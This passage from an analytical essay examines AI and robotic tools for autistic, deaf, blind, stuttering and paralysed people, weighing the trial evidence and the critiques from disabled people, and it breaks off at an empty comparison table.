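Many of the tools borrow from applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a family of therapies that teach behaviour through prompts and rewards. In the doctoral thesis *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) finds that the typical therapy session with a robot uses ABA techniques. In discrete trial training, the most structured form of ABA, a therapist might sit across a table from a child and say "look at me". If the child does not look, the therapist gives a hint, such as holding a toy beside her eyes. When the child looks, she immediately offers praise or a sweet, notes the result and starts again. Over many repetitions, she phases out the hints. Nazarati uses chimes and stars as rewards in the same way.

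Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the approach famous in 1987. He reported that 9 of 19 young autistic children reached "normal functioning" after at least two years of treatment for about 40 hours a week. By this he meant a typical IQ score and a successful first year in an ordinary school class. Only one of 40 children who had ten hours a week or less reached it. He had not assigned the children to groups at random, and his therapists sometimes slapped a child on the thigh for unwanted behaviour.

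Defenders of ABA say that its methods can serve many goals. A therapist can use them to teach a child to ask for a drink, use the toilet or stop at a kerb, or to stop a child from banging his head against a wall. Defenders add that therapists no longer slap children, and that newer, "naturalistic" versions teach during play that the child has chosen. *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues, 2024) opposes most of the work on robots for autism, but accepts that some evidence supports naturalistic and technology-based versions of ABA. It says that ABA otherwise mostly lacks rigorous evidence.

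Autistic critics object to the goals therapists choose and to what the training is like for the child. ABA rewards what an observer can see, so a child can earn the reward by looking attentive while feeling miserable. Many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or painful, according to Hundt and colleagues. Therapists have also used ABA to stop harmless habits such as hand-flapping, which many autistic people do to calm themselves or because they are happy. Critics say such training teaches children to mask, which Hundt and colleagues link to poorer mental health.

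The harms are hard to count because few researchers have looked for them. Drug trials have to record side effects, but Hundt and colleagues report that harmful effects of ABA go largely unmonitored and may be common. Without records of harm, neither critics nor defenders can say how many children ABA hurts or whether its benefits outweigh the harm. Defenders are right that prompts and rewards could teach a child to say "stop" as readily as to make eye contact, but a developer who rewards seconds of gaze has chosen to teach eye contact.

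### Robots that prompt and praise

In *Developing and Validating a Supervised Autonomous Robotic System for Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Cao, Esteban and colleagues (2019) argue that a robot can give a child social cues while keeping the interaction simple. For example, a robot can turn its head without the many facial movements a person might make at the same time.

The best-known home study is Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues' *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (2018). Twelve autistic children aged 6 to 12 spent up to half an hour a day for a month with a parent or grandparent and a tabletop robot about 30 centimetres tall. The robot had animated eyes and could turn its head and body. It began each session with a story and then ran three games on a touch screen. In one, the child built a rocket from parts while the adult looked away, then the screen cleared and the child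 had to explain to the adult how to build the same rocket. The next round of a game was harder if the child got more than 75% right and easier if the child got less than 25% right.

The robot was also meant to direct the child's gaze. A camera estimated which way the child's head was facing. When the child faced the robot, the robot turned towards the screen. Once the child looked at the screen, the robot turned towards the adult to encourage the child to look there too. Following another person's gaze to share an interest is called joint attention, and researchers regard it as a foundation for later social skills.

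To find out whether the children used this skill with people, a researcher played with each child away from the robot and gave six natural prompts, such as saying the child's name. Scassellati and colleagues had usable scores for nine children. The average score was 16.9 one month before the robot arrived, 15.7 on its first day, 20.9 on its last day and 18.2 one month after it left. By then, about half the gain since the robot's first day had gone, and what remained was small enough to be due to chance.

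The adults at home also reported improvement, but their reports are weak evidence. On the first day all twelve rated the child's eye contact with them 3 out of 5, which suggests they were using the middle score as a starting point rather than judging what they had seen. On the last day the average was 3.75. The study had no control group and could not separate the robot's effect from that of the games or of a daily half-hour with an attentive adult. The children's scores had not risen in the month before the robot came, so some part of the intervention probably helped for a while.

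Larger trials took years to appear. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of robots that taught joint attention, imitation and turn-taking. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 clinic sessions of either robot-assisted or conventional therapy. In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions, and the robot group used a simpler set-up suited to schools and homes. Robot-assisted and conventional therapy led to equivalent results in both trials, and children in the first trial were more engaged with the robot. A human therapist still supervised the robot sessions, as Byford notes in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*.

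An equivalent result can mean that both treatments worked or that neither did. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders (DREAM-RCT)*, lists the comparison treatment as discrete trial training or cognitive behavioural therapy. If a dozen sessions of discrete trial training do little for a four-year-old, an equivalent result means the robot did little too. Children also learn a good deal in a few months without therapy. Only an untreated group could rule out these explanations, and David and colleagues acknowledged that the trial didn't have one, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026).

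Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, reports on a trial that did include a control group. Children who had sessions with the robot improved more in communication and social interaction than both the control group and children who had similar sessions with a human therapist. This result is stronger for robots than that of David and colleagues, and the two studies together don't settle whether a robot is better than a therapist or only as good.

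Engagement is a less neutral measure than it sounds. The Star reports that David and colleagues measured it by smiles and eye contact, so an autistic child who listens closely while looking at the floor would score as bored. Developers also want robots to detect engagement automatically and respond when a child loses interest. USC Viterbi's *Socially Assistive Robot Helps Children with Autism Learn* (2020) describes a home study in which researchers analysed data from seven children and concluded that the robot could have detected their engagement with 90% accuracy. Such a detector depends on what people have labelled as engagement, just as the gait network depended on the hospital's scores.

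### Glasses that name emotions

Superpower Glass, a system from Stanford University, runs on Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small camera and display. The camera films the face of whoever the child is looking at. A phone app sorts the expression into a category such as "happy" or "angry", and the glasses relay the result to the child. Families can turn this into a game in which a parent pulls a face and the child guesses the emotion. The software can only classify a face by how it would look to the people who labelled its training pictures, so it may label a polite smile as happiness.

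The first home test, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool for social-affective learning in children with autism*, involved 14 families and no control group. Parents' ratings of their children's autistic traits improved, and 12 families said that their child made more eye contact. The children had the glasses for 4 to 19 weeks, and those who had them longer did not improve more. The researchers suggested that the glasses might work equally well however long a child had them. The same pattern would appear if the glasses had no effect and parents expected to see progress, but 14 children are too few to tell which explanation is right.

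Catalin Voss and colleagues followed this with a randomised trial in 2019 of 71 autistic children with an average age of eight, all of whom continued behavioural therapy at home. Forty also used the glasses for 20 minutes four times a week, three times with family and once with the therapist, according to Psychiatric News' *Smart glasses may help improve social…* (2019). After six weeks, these children had gained 4.6 points more than the others on the social part of the Vineland scale, which rates everyday skills. This was about a third of the scale's standard deviation of 15. Voss and colleagues described the gain as comparable to those from standard therapy.

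The trial had four main measures. Testing several measures makes a positive result by chance more likely, so the researchers set a stricter threshold for each. Only the Vineland score met it. Parents supply the information for that score, and they knew whether their child had the glasses. The children with glasses also got 80 minutes a week of organised attention that the others did not, and using a deck of cards showing faces might have provided the same attention. The trial is reasonable evidence that the whole package helped a little over six weeks, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the glasses themselves.

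According to OrthoAtlanta's *Smartphone App May Boost Social Skills in Kids With Autism*, the long-term effects of the glasses on children were unknown at the time, and families could not buy the system. Google stopped selling Glass in 2023. The company Brain Power also used Google Glass to build a rival system, called Empowered Brain. *Feasibility of an Autism-Focused Augmented Reality Smartglasses System* (Liu, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017) introduces the company's work by describing autism in terms of "fundamental deficits". Shew uses the term technoableism for this combination of an empowering name and a user described as defective. The company did at least look for harm in a study of 18 users, reported in *Safety and Lack of Negative Effects* (Sahin, Keshav and colleagues, 2018), though all four researchers worked for Brain Power.

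### Robots that make up their own lines

Most earlier robots followed scripts. Scassellati and colleagues prepared every opening story in advance and said this would be impractical for a programme much longer than a month, a limit that language models remove.

Mishra, Welch and Popa (2024), in *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, used large language models and a robot to teach autistic children to work out what other people think and feel. The method is recognisably discrete trial training. One model invents a social situation, and a second writes a question about it with three possible answers. If a therapist approves them, the robot describes the situation aloud and asks the question. The therapist then judges the child's reply. If it is correct, the robot praises the child. If not, the robot repeats the question and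 gives the three answers as a hint.

The models learned from about 38,000 examples of "social commonsense", each with a situation, a question and three answers, one of which counts as correct. Suppose the robot describes a boy who tells his aunt he dislikes the jumper she knitted, and asks how she feels. "Hurt" would probably count as correct. An autistic child might say "glad that he told her", because that is how the child would feel. Some aunts would feel that way too, but the child would get no praise. The training examples and the therapist's judgement both bring in an idea of what a normal answer is.

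Echo-Teddy, a talking teddy bear from South Korea, allows more open conversation. An online service transcribes the child's speech, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes a reply, guided by instructions about how to talk to that child. A synthetic voice speaks the reply while a motor moves the bear. In *Echo-Teddy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose fur because some autistic children find realistic robot faces overwhelming, and they recognise in their design principles that many autistic children avoid eye contact. Under the same principles, the robot should also reduce "interfering behaviours". Carers and teachers can choose the bear's topics and style of speech, so the adults decide which behaviours count as interfering.

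Neither team had tried its robot with an autistic child when it reported its results. Mishra and colleagues asked four specialists to run ten-minute sessions in which a researcher played the child. The specialists found these sessions no more tiring than ordinary ones and thought they went better. Lee and colleagues relied on their own reflections and on interviews with five specialists in special education. These opinions can help developers fix a slow reply or an awkward voice, but they are not evidence that a child would learn anything from the robot or want to talk to it. Newer language models would make both robots more fluent, but fluency is not evidence of these benefits either.

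### Do the gains carry over to daily life?

A child can improve with a robot without changing how they behave towards people. In *Using a socially assistive robot to improve attention in children* (2026), four children with considerable support needs made more frequent and longer eye contact with a robot than with a human instructor, and all four preferred the robot. That is a good result if the aim is a lesson the child enjoys, but not if the aim is more eye contact with people, because the extra eye contact was with the robot.

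*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 autistic children in China, aged five to nine, who had owned a Qrobot for up to three months. Qrobot is a penguin-shaped consumer robot that talks, plays stories and runs quizzes, some of them about emotions. The researchers randomly assigned half the families to keep using it and asked the other half to hide it for eight weeks. They had results for 37 children at the end.

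| Measure | Kept the robot: start → end | Put the robot away: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by parents (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Interest in other people, rated by parents | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy, rated by parents | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Emotions recognised in 28 photographs of eyes | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |

Children who kept the robot became less anxious, but the other group did better on every social measure. One parent said her son could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. A parent in the other group said her son began in the third week to bring her picture books and ask her to read.

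The picture books suggest another explanation, which is that the children may have improved because their parents spent more time with them. Of the 18 families who put the robot away and finished the study, 11 said they had started doing more together, such as reading or playing outdoors. If that explains the improvement, the robot did no damage beyond filling that time. Parents also knew which group they were in, which could have biased their ratings, and three of the four measures in the table depend on those ratings. The photograph test is less open to this bias, and its results went in the same direction. The robot kept no record of its use, so Meng and colleagues could not check whether children who used it more did worse.

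Design may explain the difference from the 2018 home study. Scassellati and colleagues' robot kept directing the child towards the adult in the room and stopped after half an hour. Qrobot is a general companion that a child can use alone in a corner, as one boy did whenever guests came. Meng and colleagues recommend designing the robot to hand over to people and planning how to phase it out.

They also rightly treat lower anxiety as a real benefit. A child might well prefer feeling calmer to recognising three more emotions in photographs, but none of the main trials measured success by what the child preferred. Parents in the withdrawal group described children who asked for the robot at first and then adapted. The researchers had told families to watch for lasting distress from losing the robot, which is easier to notice than harm from being trained by it.

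Some newer projects have more practical goals. Two registered trials use iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. ISRCTN's *Using robots-assisted training to boost social skills in children with autism* describes a trial that aims to improve children's understanding of other people's minds. ISRCTN's *Using robot-assisted training to support action sequencing and autonomy in children with neurodevelopmental conditions* describes one in which the robot practises routines with children, such as brushing their teeth, packing a school bag or visiting a shop. Being able to pack his own bag is useful to a child even if other people don't think he looks less autistic.

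### What researchers build and whom they ask

To find out how common the therapeutic approach is, Rizvi and colleagues collected 142 papers on robots for autistic people from 2016 to 2022, mostly from conferences and journals on human-robot interaction. Three of the researchers read the papers and sorted the robots by proposed use, such as treatment, diagnosis or support. Of the 142 papers, 122 (86%) focused on treatment or diagnosis, and 93.5% applied the medical model. Rizvi gives the count for the second figure as 129 papers, which would be 91%, but either number is a large majority.

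That majority is partly a result of how Rizvi and colleagues classified the robots. They counted every robot for therapy or skills training as an example of the medical model, whatever its makers believed, so the iCub trial on packing a school bag would probably be included. The figure is therefore good evidence that researchers mostly build robots to train autistic people, but weaker evidence that they all regard autism as a defect.

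Rizvi and colleagues also found that in most of the 76 studies with humanlike robots, the robot acted as a mentor to the autistic person, while less humanlike robots more often acted as peers. Rizvi argues that a humanlike mentor implies that autistic people fall short of being human and that a machine can help them become human. That seems too strong, because people learn languages from software without anyone doubting their humanity. Only 14% of the studies used robots without humanlike features, although earlier research suggests that autistic children prefer such robots.

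The strongest results concern participation. Nearly 90% of the papers reported no input from autistic people at the design stage, and 18% consulted only others, such as therapists, carers and teachers. UC San Diego's *Computer science researchers are getting it wrong when it comes to autism inclusivity* says researchers don't bother to ask autistic people whether they need the technology, though some may have asked and not reported it. David and colleagues are a partial exception, since Byford reports that they consulted children as well as parents and teachers about their trials. The studies included children far more often than adults, whom 86% left out.

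Katta Spiel and colleagues raised a related concern in a 2019 review of technology research involving autistic children. They examined the purpose of each technology and who it was really for. According to Rizvi's summary, they found that the children were often a secondary audience for purposes that other people had defined. An eye-contact game fits this description, because the child plays it but the teacher or parents want the result.

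Hundt and colleagues examined 12 reviews of robots for autism published since 2020, and judged that more of them exaggerated how well the robots work than accurately reported how thin the evidence is. Several reviews recommended eye-contact training, which Hundt and colleagues identify as the most common application, without discussing that it can hurt. Only one review, written with autistic people, seriously considered what autistic people want from research, and treatments rank near the bottom of those priorities. Hundt and colleagues' workshop paper is short and openly provocative, and they do not explain how they chose the reviews. But their advice to test robots against alternatives without a robot is sound, and this kind of comparison would have made the trials of both robots and glasses more informative.

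### Is the deficit on one side?

Hundt and colleagues considered designing a robot for "neurotypical spectrum disorder", a parody diagnosis for people who aren't autistic. Its symptoms include a repetitive need for small talk about the weather and a tendency to find hidden meanings in plain statements. They decided against it because it might hurt people, and suggested that developers of robots for autistic people consider stopping for the same reason.

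The parody draws on a serious theory, the double empathy problem, which the autistic British sociologist Damian Milton proposed in 2012. It holds that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, and it is also the idea behind NeuroBridge, the program with the AI character Julia. Milton argued that people notice only the autistic person's part in the misreading because the other person's way of communicating is more common. If Milton is right, two autistic people should get on fairly well and mixed pairs should struggle, whereas if autistic people simply lacked social skill, two autistic people together should do worst of all.

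Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested these predictions in 2020 using a version of the game telephone. A researcher told a story to one adult, who retold it to a second, and so on along a chain of eight. Some chains included only autistic people, some only non-autistic people, and some a mix. The autistic chains preserved as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost more. Hundt and colleagues cite this as an elegant demonstration of the theory.

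The second half of the result did not replicate. When Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people in 2025, all three kinds of chain passed on the story equally well. This is evidence against the idea that mixed groups inevitably communicate worse, and even stronger evidence against the idea that autistic adults are poor communicators, since they did as well as everyone else in every kind of chain. Autistic and non-autistic participants still tended to prefer people from their own group, so the problem may have more to do with whether people like each other than with whether they understand each other.

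An earlier experiment by Noah Sasson and colleagues supports that reading. They showed non-autistic people brief recordings of autistic and non-autistic adults introducing themselves. Within seconds, viewers formed worse impressions of the autistic adults and were less willing to talk to them or sit near them. The difference disappeared when other participants read only the words, so the viewers were reacting to how the autistic adults looked and sounded.

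A developer could respond to these findings by training autistic people to look and sound more typical, since how they look and sound is what puts strangers off, or by training strangers to be slower to judge, as NeuroBridge tries to do. The experiments don't show which approach is better, but they undermine the usual reason for training autistic people, which is that they are the ones who cannot communicate.

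These experiments involved adults who could hear a story and retell it, so we can learn much less from them about a child like Ahmed, who used about thirty words when he joined the Nazarati study. His classmates can learn that he may be listening when he looks away. He would still be better off with more ways to ask for what he wants, and the double empathy problem is no reason to avoid teaching him some.

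## What do AI tools for speech, hearing, sight and movement try to change?

Some AI tools for speech, hearing, sight and movement give people more ways to do things without making them behave any differently. A tablet that speaks a word aloud when a child taps its picture, for example, would give Ahmed more ways to ask for things. Other tools aim to make people speak, hear, see or walk more typically. Developers often use the same technique for both. Speech recognition can caption a meeting for a deaf employee or count how often her colleague stutters.

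### Stuttering and unclear speech

People who stutter repeat or stretch sounds, or briefly cannot get a word out. Some software trains them to stutter less by detecting these moments and giving feedback. Other software changes what the audience hears or reads instead of how the person speaks. FluentSpeech, which Ziyue Jiang and colleagues described in 2023, finds the stuttered parts of a recording, removes them and generates new sound to join the rest. Some captioning programs also leave out stuttered words by default, according to *Cripping AI*.

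Edited captions are easier to read, and some speakers will like them. But many people who stutter want the option of captions that keep every repetition, partly to make stuttering seem ordinary. Editing captions by default overrides that preference without anyone asking the speaker, who may not know that the captions differ from what she said.

Training and editing programs both depend on labels that mark where someone stuttered. When people who stutter checked a widely used English dataset, they disagreed with its labels in more than 25% of the clips. They paid attention to breathing, tone and speed, while labellers who do not stutter often relied on more obvious sounds. This disagreement means that developers are training software on labels that are much less certain than they look. It doesn't prove that the people who stutter were right about each clip, since professionals also disagree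 about where a stutter begins and ends.

Some stuttering is inaudible. A woman who feels she is about to block on the word "Tuesday" may say "the day after Monday" instead. A program that counts audible stutters would record an improvement, although she avoided the word she wanted. Training that rewards fewer audible stutters could teach her to hide her stutter, much as rewards for eye contact can teach an autistic child to mask. Developers can instead build speech recognition with people who stutter, so that it works with the way they already speak.

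Speech conversion is for people whom strangers find hard to understand, including some people with cerebral palsy, motor neurone disease or lifelong deafness. Google's Parrotron, which Fadi Biadsy and colleagues presented in 2019, converts a spoken sentence into the same words in a clear synthetic voice. Its developers trained it on recordings of many speakers, each paired with the same words in a single synthetic voice. They then adapted it to Dimitri Kanevsky, a deaf member of the team, using about 15 hours of his speech. Google's speech recogniser had an error rate of about 89% on his voice and about 33% on the converted version.

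The developers called this "normalizing" speech, and they called the owner of the target voice a "canonical speaker". Both terms plainly treat typical speech as the norm. Yet Kanevsky had a good reason to want the software, because it would let people and machines understand him. He didn't need a typical voice for that, since a written transcript would also make his words clear without replacing his voice. Google's later app, Project Relate, can show a user's words as text or repeat them in a synthetic voice, so the user can choose whichever suits the occasion.

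### Captions and hearing aids

Automatic captions are the most familiar AI tool for deaf people. In *Deaf in AI*, De Meulder (2025) describes a day in the life of a well-educated deaf person like herself. The person follows the morning news with captions. A work meeting has both captions and an interpreter, but the captions garble the jargon and the interpreter struggles to keep up. At the doctor's, the person chooses a speech-to-text app because it feels more discreet than an interpreter. Later, the same kind of app makes a simple exchange in a noisy shop long and frustrating.

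Captions suit people who read easily. In *Nothing about us without us*, Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 42 people from five continents, 33 of them deaf or hard of hearing, about sign language technology. Some hard-of-hearing respondents said that captions met many of their needs. Deaf people are more likely to prefer signing, and those who had little access to any language in early childhood may find written language difficult. Human captioners can do things that software often cannot. Whittaker and colleagues describe captioners who build a personal dictionary for each client, so that a chemist's captioner learns the names of her compounds.

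Hearing devices change the sound that reaches the user's ear. A hearing aid makes sound louder, but this helps little in a restaurant if it amplifies the cutlery as well as the conversation. Some newer aids, including a model that Phonak launched in 2024, use a neural network to separate speech from other sounds and make those sounds quieter. Engineers train such networks to recover clean speech from mixtures of speech and noise, which assumes that the user wants to hear speech. That is usually true in a restaurant, but less often at a concert or when someone is walking behind the user on a dark street.

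A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the inner ear and stimulates the hearing nerve. Bariffi (2026), in *Mind, machine, and the law*, accepts that these implants can help people with profound hearing loss take part in social life. Deaf people have long disagreed about the implants, especially for children too young to choose, and better sound processing would not settle that disagreement.

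### Gloves, cameras and sign language

Sign language gloves are popular with engineering students and the reporters who cover their projects. Sensors record how the wearer's fingers bend, software matches the pattern to a letter or word, and a phone displays or speaks the result. At best, the gloves recognise some of the handshapes of American Sign Language, though news reports often describe them as translating the language.

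Signers also use their faces, the space around them and the movement of their bodies, often all at once. Sixth Tone's *Signs of Unity* (2024) explains that in standard Chinese Sign Language, the direction of the palm in the sign for "help" shows who receives the help. If the palm faces the other person and the signer looks questioning, the sign means "Can I help you?" A glove that recognised only the handshape would produce "help", which a hearing person might take as a plea. A better glove could also track the palm's direction, but not the facial expression that makes the sign a question.

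Gloves also translate in only one direction. A deaf customer would have to wear them so that a hearing shopkeeper could understand the customer's signing, but they would not translate the shopkeeper's reply. Atwell and colleagues note that many deaf people rejected the gloves, partly in objection to audism, the belief that hearing people are superior. Whittaker and colleagues attribute years of failed sign recognition projects largely to the lack of deaf people and signers on the teams.

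In August 2026, Google released SL2T ("sign language to text"), a model trained on 100,000 hours of data in more than 50 sign languages, according to *手语人工智能首次进入消费级* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Software reduces video of the signer's face, hands and body to a set of moving points, so the phone does not have to send the video to Google. The model then translates the points directly into text. Many earlier systems first gave each sign a written label, which discarded much of the information carried by space and movement.

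SL2T works on Pixel 11 phones and so far supports only American Sign Language. People can sign a message or a web search instead of typing it, and in tests they found this faster and more pleasant than typing in English. These are modest uses, within the limit reported in *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'* (Glenn, 2026). Companies also sell translation into sign language. Signapse offers AI-generated British and American signing for websites, public signs and live video. *G&L CEO Alexander Leschinsky talks AI-powered sign language* (Nathans-Kelly, 2026) describes a German Sign Language product for live streams.

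Some researchers in this field openly state their assumptions about who is normal. *A two-way translation system of Chinese sign language based on computer vision* (2023) introduces its work with the claim that deaf people "cannot communicate through language as normal people do", but use sign language. The wording implies that only hearing people are normal and that signing is not language.

### Whose signing counts as correct?

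Developers train sign language translation systems on video of signing with matching speech or text. Television programmes with an interpreter supply plenty of it, so an interpreter's signing often becomes the model's ground truth. De Meulder points out that most interpreters are hearing people who learned to sign later in life, and that signing while listening to a broadcast differs from how deaf people sign to one another. Her example is SignGPT, a British project with £8.45 million in funding, whose data includes interpreted material and whose lead researchers are all hearing.

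Deaf viewers in China often cannot follow sign language interpreting on television. *Cripping AI* cites a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers there, published in 2013, in which fewer than 10% could fully understand the interpreters on television. Hearing interpreters usually keep the grammar of spoken Chinese when they sign, which *Cripping AI* compares to translating *quatre-vingts*, the French for 80, as "four-twenties". Sixth Tone reports a 2021 survey in which fewer than 30% of deaf people understood most or all of the interpreting on television news, and nearly 40% understood little or none. The surveys measured different levels of understanding, so they don't show whether interpreting improved.

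The broadcasters' choice of signs is probably also part of the problem. Signs vary a great deal between Chinese regions, and broadcasters use an official standard that many deaf people have never needed to learn. A system trained on these broadcasts would learn both the interpreters' Chinese grammar and the official signs. If its developers also tested it on similar broadcasts, a high score would mean that it closely matched signing that many viewers cannot follow. How far this applies to SL2T depends on how much of its 100,000 hours came from interpreters.

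Most people in Atwell and colleagues' survey favoured developing sign language technology. Their two most common worries, each chosen by 28 of the 42 respondents, were that hearing people would make the money and that few deaf people would lead or contribute. About half of the 21 deaf respondents worried about how well the systems work, compared with a quarter of the 12 who were hard of hearing. The sample is small, and the survey was in writing, which may have put off some of those who most prefer to sign. But the results suggest that many deaf people object less to the technology than to who controls it.

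### Describing pictures and restoring sight

A blind person can photograph the label on a tin and ask a chatbot what is inside. Image description is an accommodation because it turns the picture into words and leaves the person's eyes as they are. But the words can still reflect what sighted people notice. Developers often train and test these systems on descriptions written by paid sighted workers, who usually don't know why the blind person took the photograph. *Cripping AI* reports that the systems often miss details that blind people need, such as the nutrition information on food.

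Sighted people also set the standard for a good photograph. Researchers have worked hard to teach blind people to take sharper, better-framed pictures, although a sighted person can often read a product's brand in a blurred one. Developers could instead make the software better at handling blurred pictures. Navigation software can have a similar fault. It often steers people towards the widest open space, but someone with a white cane may find their way by the walls and objects along its edge.

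A single neutral description may not be the right goal either. John Lee Clark, a Deafblind writer, recalls that his best interpreter was an untrained man with strong opinions, whose descriptions were so direct that Clark could work out for himself what was going on in the room. Software could offer several descriptions of a picture, perhaps one from a car enthusiast and another from a designer, and let the user compare them. But comparing them takes longer, and someone who has to find the right medicine would rather have one correct answer.

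Visual implants try to restore some sight. PRIMA, one of the most advanced, is for people who have lost the centre of their vision to macular degeneration, a common eye disease of old age. A camera in a pair of glasses films the scene, and a pocket computer processes the picture. The glasses project it in infrared light onto a chip two millimetres wide beneath the retina. The chip turns the light into small electrical pulses that stimulate surviving nerve cells. Frank Holz and colleagues published a trial in 2025 in which 38 people received the implant. Of the 32 tested a year later, 26 could read at least two lines further down an eye chart with the device than they could before the operation.

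The glasses also magnify the picture, so the reading scores depend on the camera as well as the implant. Nineteen people had serious side effects, most of which cleared up within two months. PRIMA does not restore ordinary sight, but people who have read all their lives may well accept the risks to read again. Someone born blind, who reads quickly by touch or by ear, has much less to gain from slow reading by eye.

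Someone who receives an implant also depends on its manufacturer. Second Sight, an American company, sold an earlier retinal implant called Argus II to more than 350 people and then abandoned it, leaving them with hardware in their eyes that nobody would repair or upgrade. Their position was much like that of the Australian woman whose seizure-warning implant Shew defends. Their experience is a reason to judge an implant partly by what happens to its users if the company fails.

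### Exoskeletons and brain implants

In a walking exoskeleton, sensors measure the wearer's posture and movement, and a controller uses the readings to trigger the joint motors for the next step. Most paralysed users also need crutches for balance. AI can make the controller adapt to different movements. Shuzhen Luo and colleagues reported in 2024 that a controller they had trained entirely in computer simulation reduced the energy people used in walking by about 24%. The people in the test had no impairment, so the result is good evidence for the training method but little evidence of how well such a device would serve someone who is paralysed.

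van Grunsven (2024), in *Disabled Body‐Minds in Hostile Environments*, is more concerned with how engineers and journalists imagine the user. In the articles she examines, disabled people are inactive and dependent until an exoskeleton rescues them. The articles leave out the swollen, sweaty limbs, the icy pavements and the arguments with insurers. They also leave out the many wheelchair users who think the chair does its job perfectly well. One of them, the artist Sue Austin, uses hers to dive among coral reefs.

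van Grunsven adds a grim detail about Bill Peace, the blogger who objected to stories of this kind. He died of an infected pressure wound, a common danger for people who sit all day, and some insurers do not pay for the treatment of such wounds. Her evidence concerns publicity and priorities and doesn't show that exoskeletons work badly. She also says that a safe and affordable technical fix that responds to its users can help them flourish. Some paralysed people do value standing and walking. Michael Straight, a former jockey, had used his exoskeleton for years when a small fault in its wrist controller stopped it in 2024. The manufacturer at first refused to repair it because it was more than five years old. He already had the device he wanted and needed only a repair.

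Brain implants can restore an ability without making the body more typical. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on Casey Harrell, whose speech had become almost impossible to understand because of motor neurone disease. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software translates the electrical activity into speech sounds, and a language model assembles these into likely words. A computer then reads the sentence aloud in a voice modelled on recordings from before his illness. The system got about 97% of his words right from a vocabulary of 125,000.

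This is a remarkable result, but it comes from one man, and other people's brains may be harder to decode. Favouring likely words could also turn an unusual phrase into an ordinary one, though Harrell can see the text and correct it. He is still paralysed and visibly disabled, but he can talk to his family. The system's developers gave him back his own voice, rather than a standard voice like the one Parrotron produced from Kanevsky's speech.

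Bariffi warns that implants recording brain activity may reveal things their users want to keep private, and that deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send current into the brain, can alter mood and decisions. People with intellectual or psychiatric disabilities have particular reason to worry, because doctors have forced treatments on them before, including lobotomies. Bariffi bases his argument on the 2006 United Nations disability convention. He does not oppose the devices, but he wants users to give informed consent and help shape the technology, and governments to remove barriers as well as fund implants.

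### The disability dongle

Liz Jackson, a disabled designer, coined the term "disability dongle" in 2019 for a clever device that meets no need disabled people have. Her *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle* (2019) calls it a "useless solution to a problem we never knew we had". A dongle is a small adaptor for connecting a device to a machine it doesn't fit. CASTAC's *Disability Dongle*, which Jackson co-wrote, says that these inventions similarly adapt disabled people to a world built for others. Its examples include sign language gloves, glasses that read emotions and vibrating shoes for blind people.

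The shoes illustrate how such products arise. An Indian start-up called Lechal presented the white cane as a problem because it had changed little in more than a century. According to the essay, the cane has changed little because it is cheap and reliable. American students later announced a similar shoe, which one of them demonstrated while blindfolded. When Lechal's shoe went on sale, verified buyers on Amazon gave it an average of 2.5 stars out of 5, and some could not get the navigation to work.

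The stair-climbing wheelchair is the most famous dongle. After Jackson drew attention to a post about one, more than a thousand people shared it with comments, and one pointed out a ramp beside the stairs in the picture. One such chair, the Scewo Bro, costs 36,000 Swiss francs, according to Verdict. In The Daily Beast's *The Tech Industry's Sudden Interest in Disabled People Is Hollow Inspiration Porn*, a wheelchair user objects that such a chair helps one person, while a cheaper ramp could help hundreds, including people with prams.

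In a town with 40 wheelchair users, buying each of them a stair-climbing chair would cost 1.44 million francs, which would pay for 240 ramps at 6,000 francs each. For a council, the ramps are clearly the better purchase. An individual wheelchair user cannot rebuild the town, but she might be able to buy a chair. A ramp would also be of little use to her if her friends live one floor up, because a climb of three metres needs 36 metres of ramp at the common slope of one in twelve. Their building would need a lift. Verdict reports that the Scewo Bro's first series sold out, so some people evidently wanted it.

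"Useless" is therefore too strong a word for the stair-climbing chair, though it fits the gloves well. Verdict objects to the chair because it leaves the disabled buyer responsible for a problem that governments and businesses should solve by installing ramps. A council would deserve that criticism if it used the chair as a reason not to build a ramp, but the woman who bought the chair does not.

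Jackson and her co-authors sometimes apply the idea so broadly that almost any device would qualify. One founder of the company that makes Innomake, shoe sensors that detect obstacles, has a visual impairment, and the company says it involved disabled people at every stage. Jackson and her co-authors reply that designers choose whom to consult and which answers matter, so consultation can merely confirm what they already planned. That is often true, but if neither a disabled founder nor satisfied users would count against the label, it no longer distinguishes bad devices from good ones. The simplest test is whether disabled people who have other options keep using the device after the publicity ends.

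### Four questions for sorting the tools

Many deaf people choose captions, which is a strong reason not to class Ava, the captioning app, with eye-contact training, as Whittaker and colleagues did. Four questions sort such tools better than the medical field a tool belongs to or the language of its advertising:

- Who has to change?
- Who chose the goal?
- Can the user switch it off?
- Does it displace other kinds of access?

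| Tool | Who has to change? | Who chose the goal? | Can the user switch it off? | Does it displace other access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
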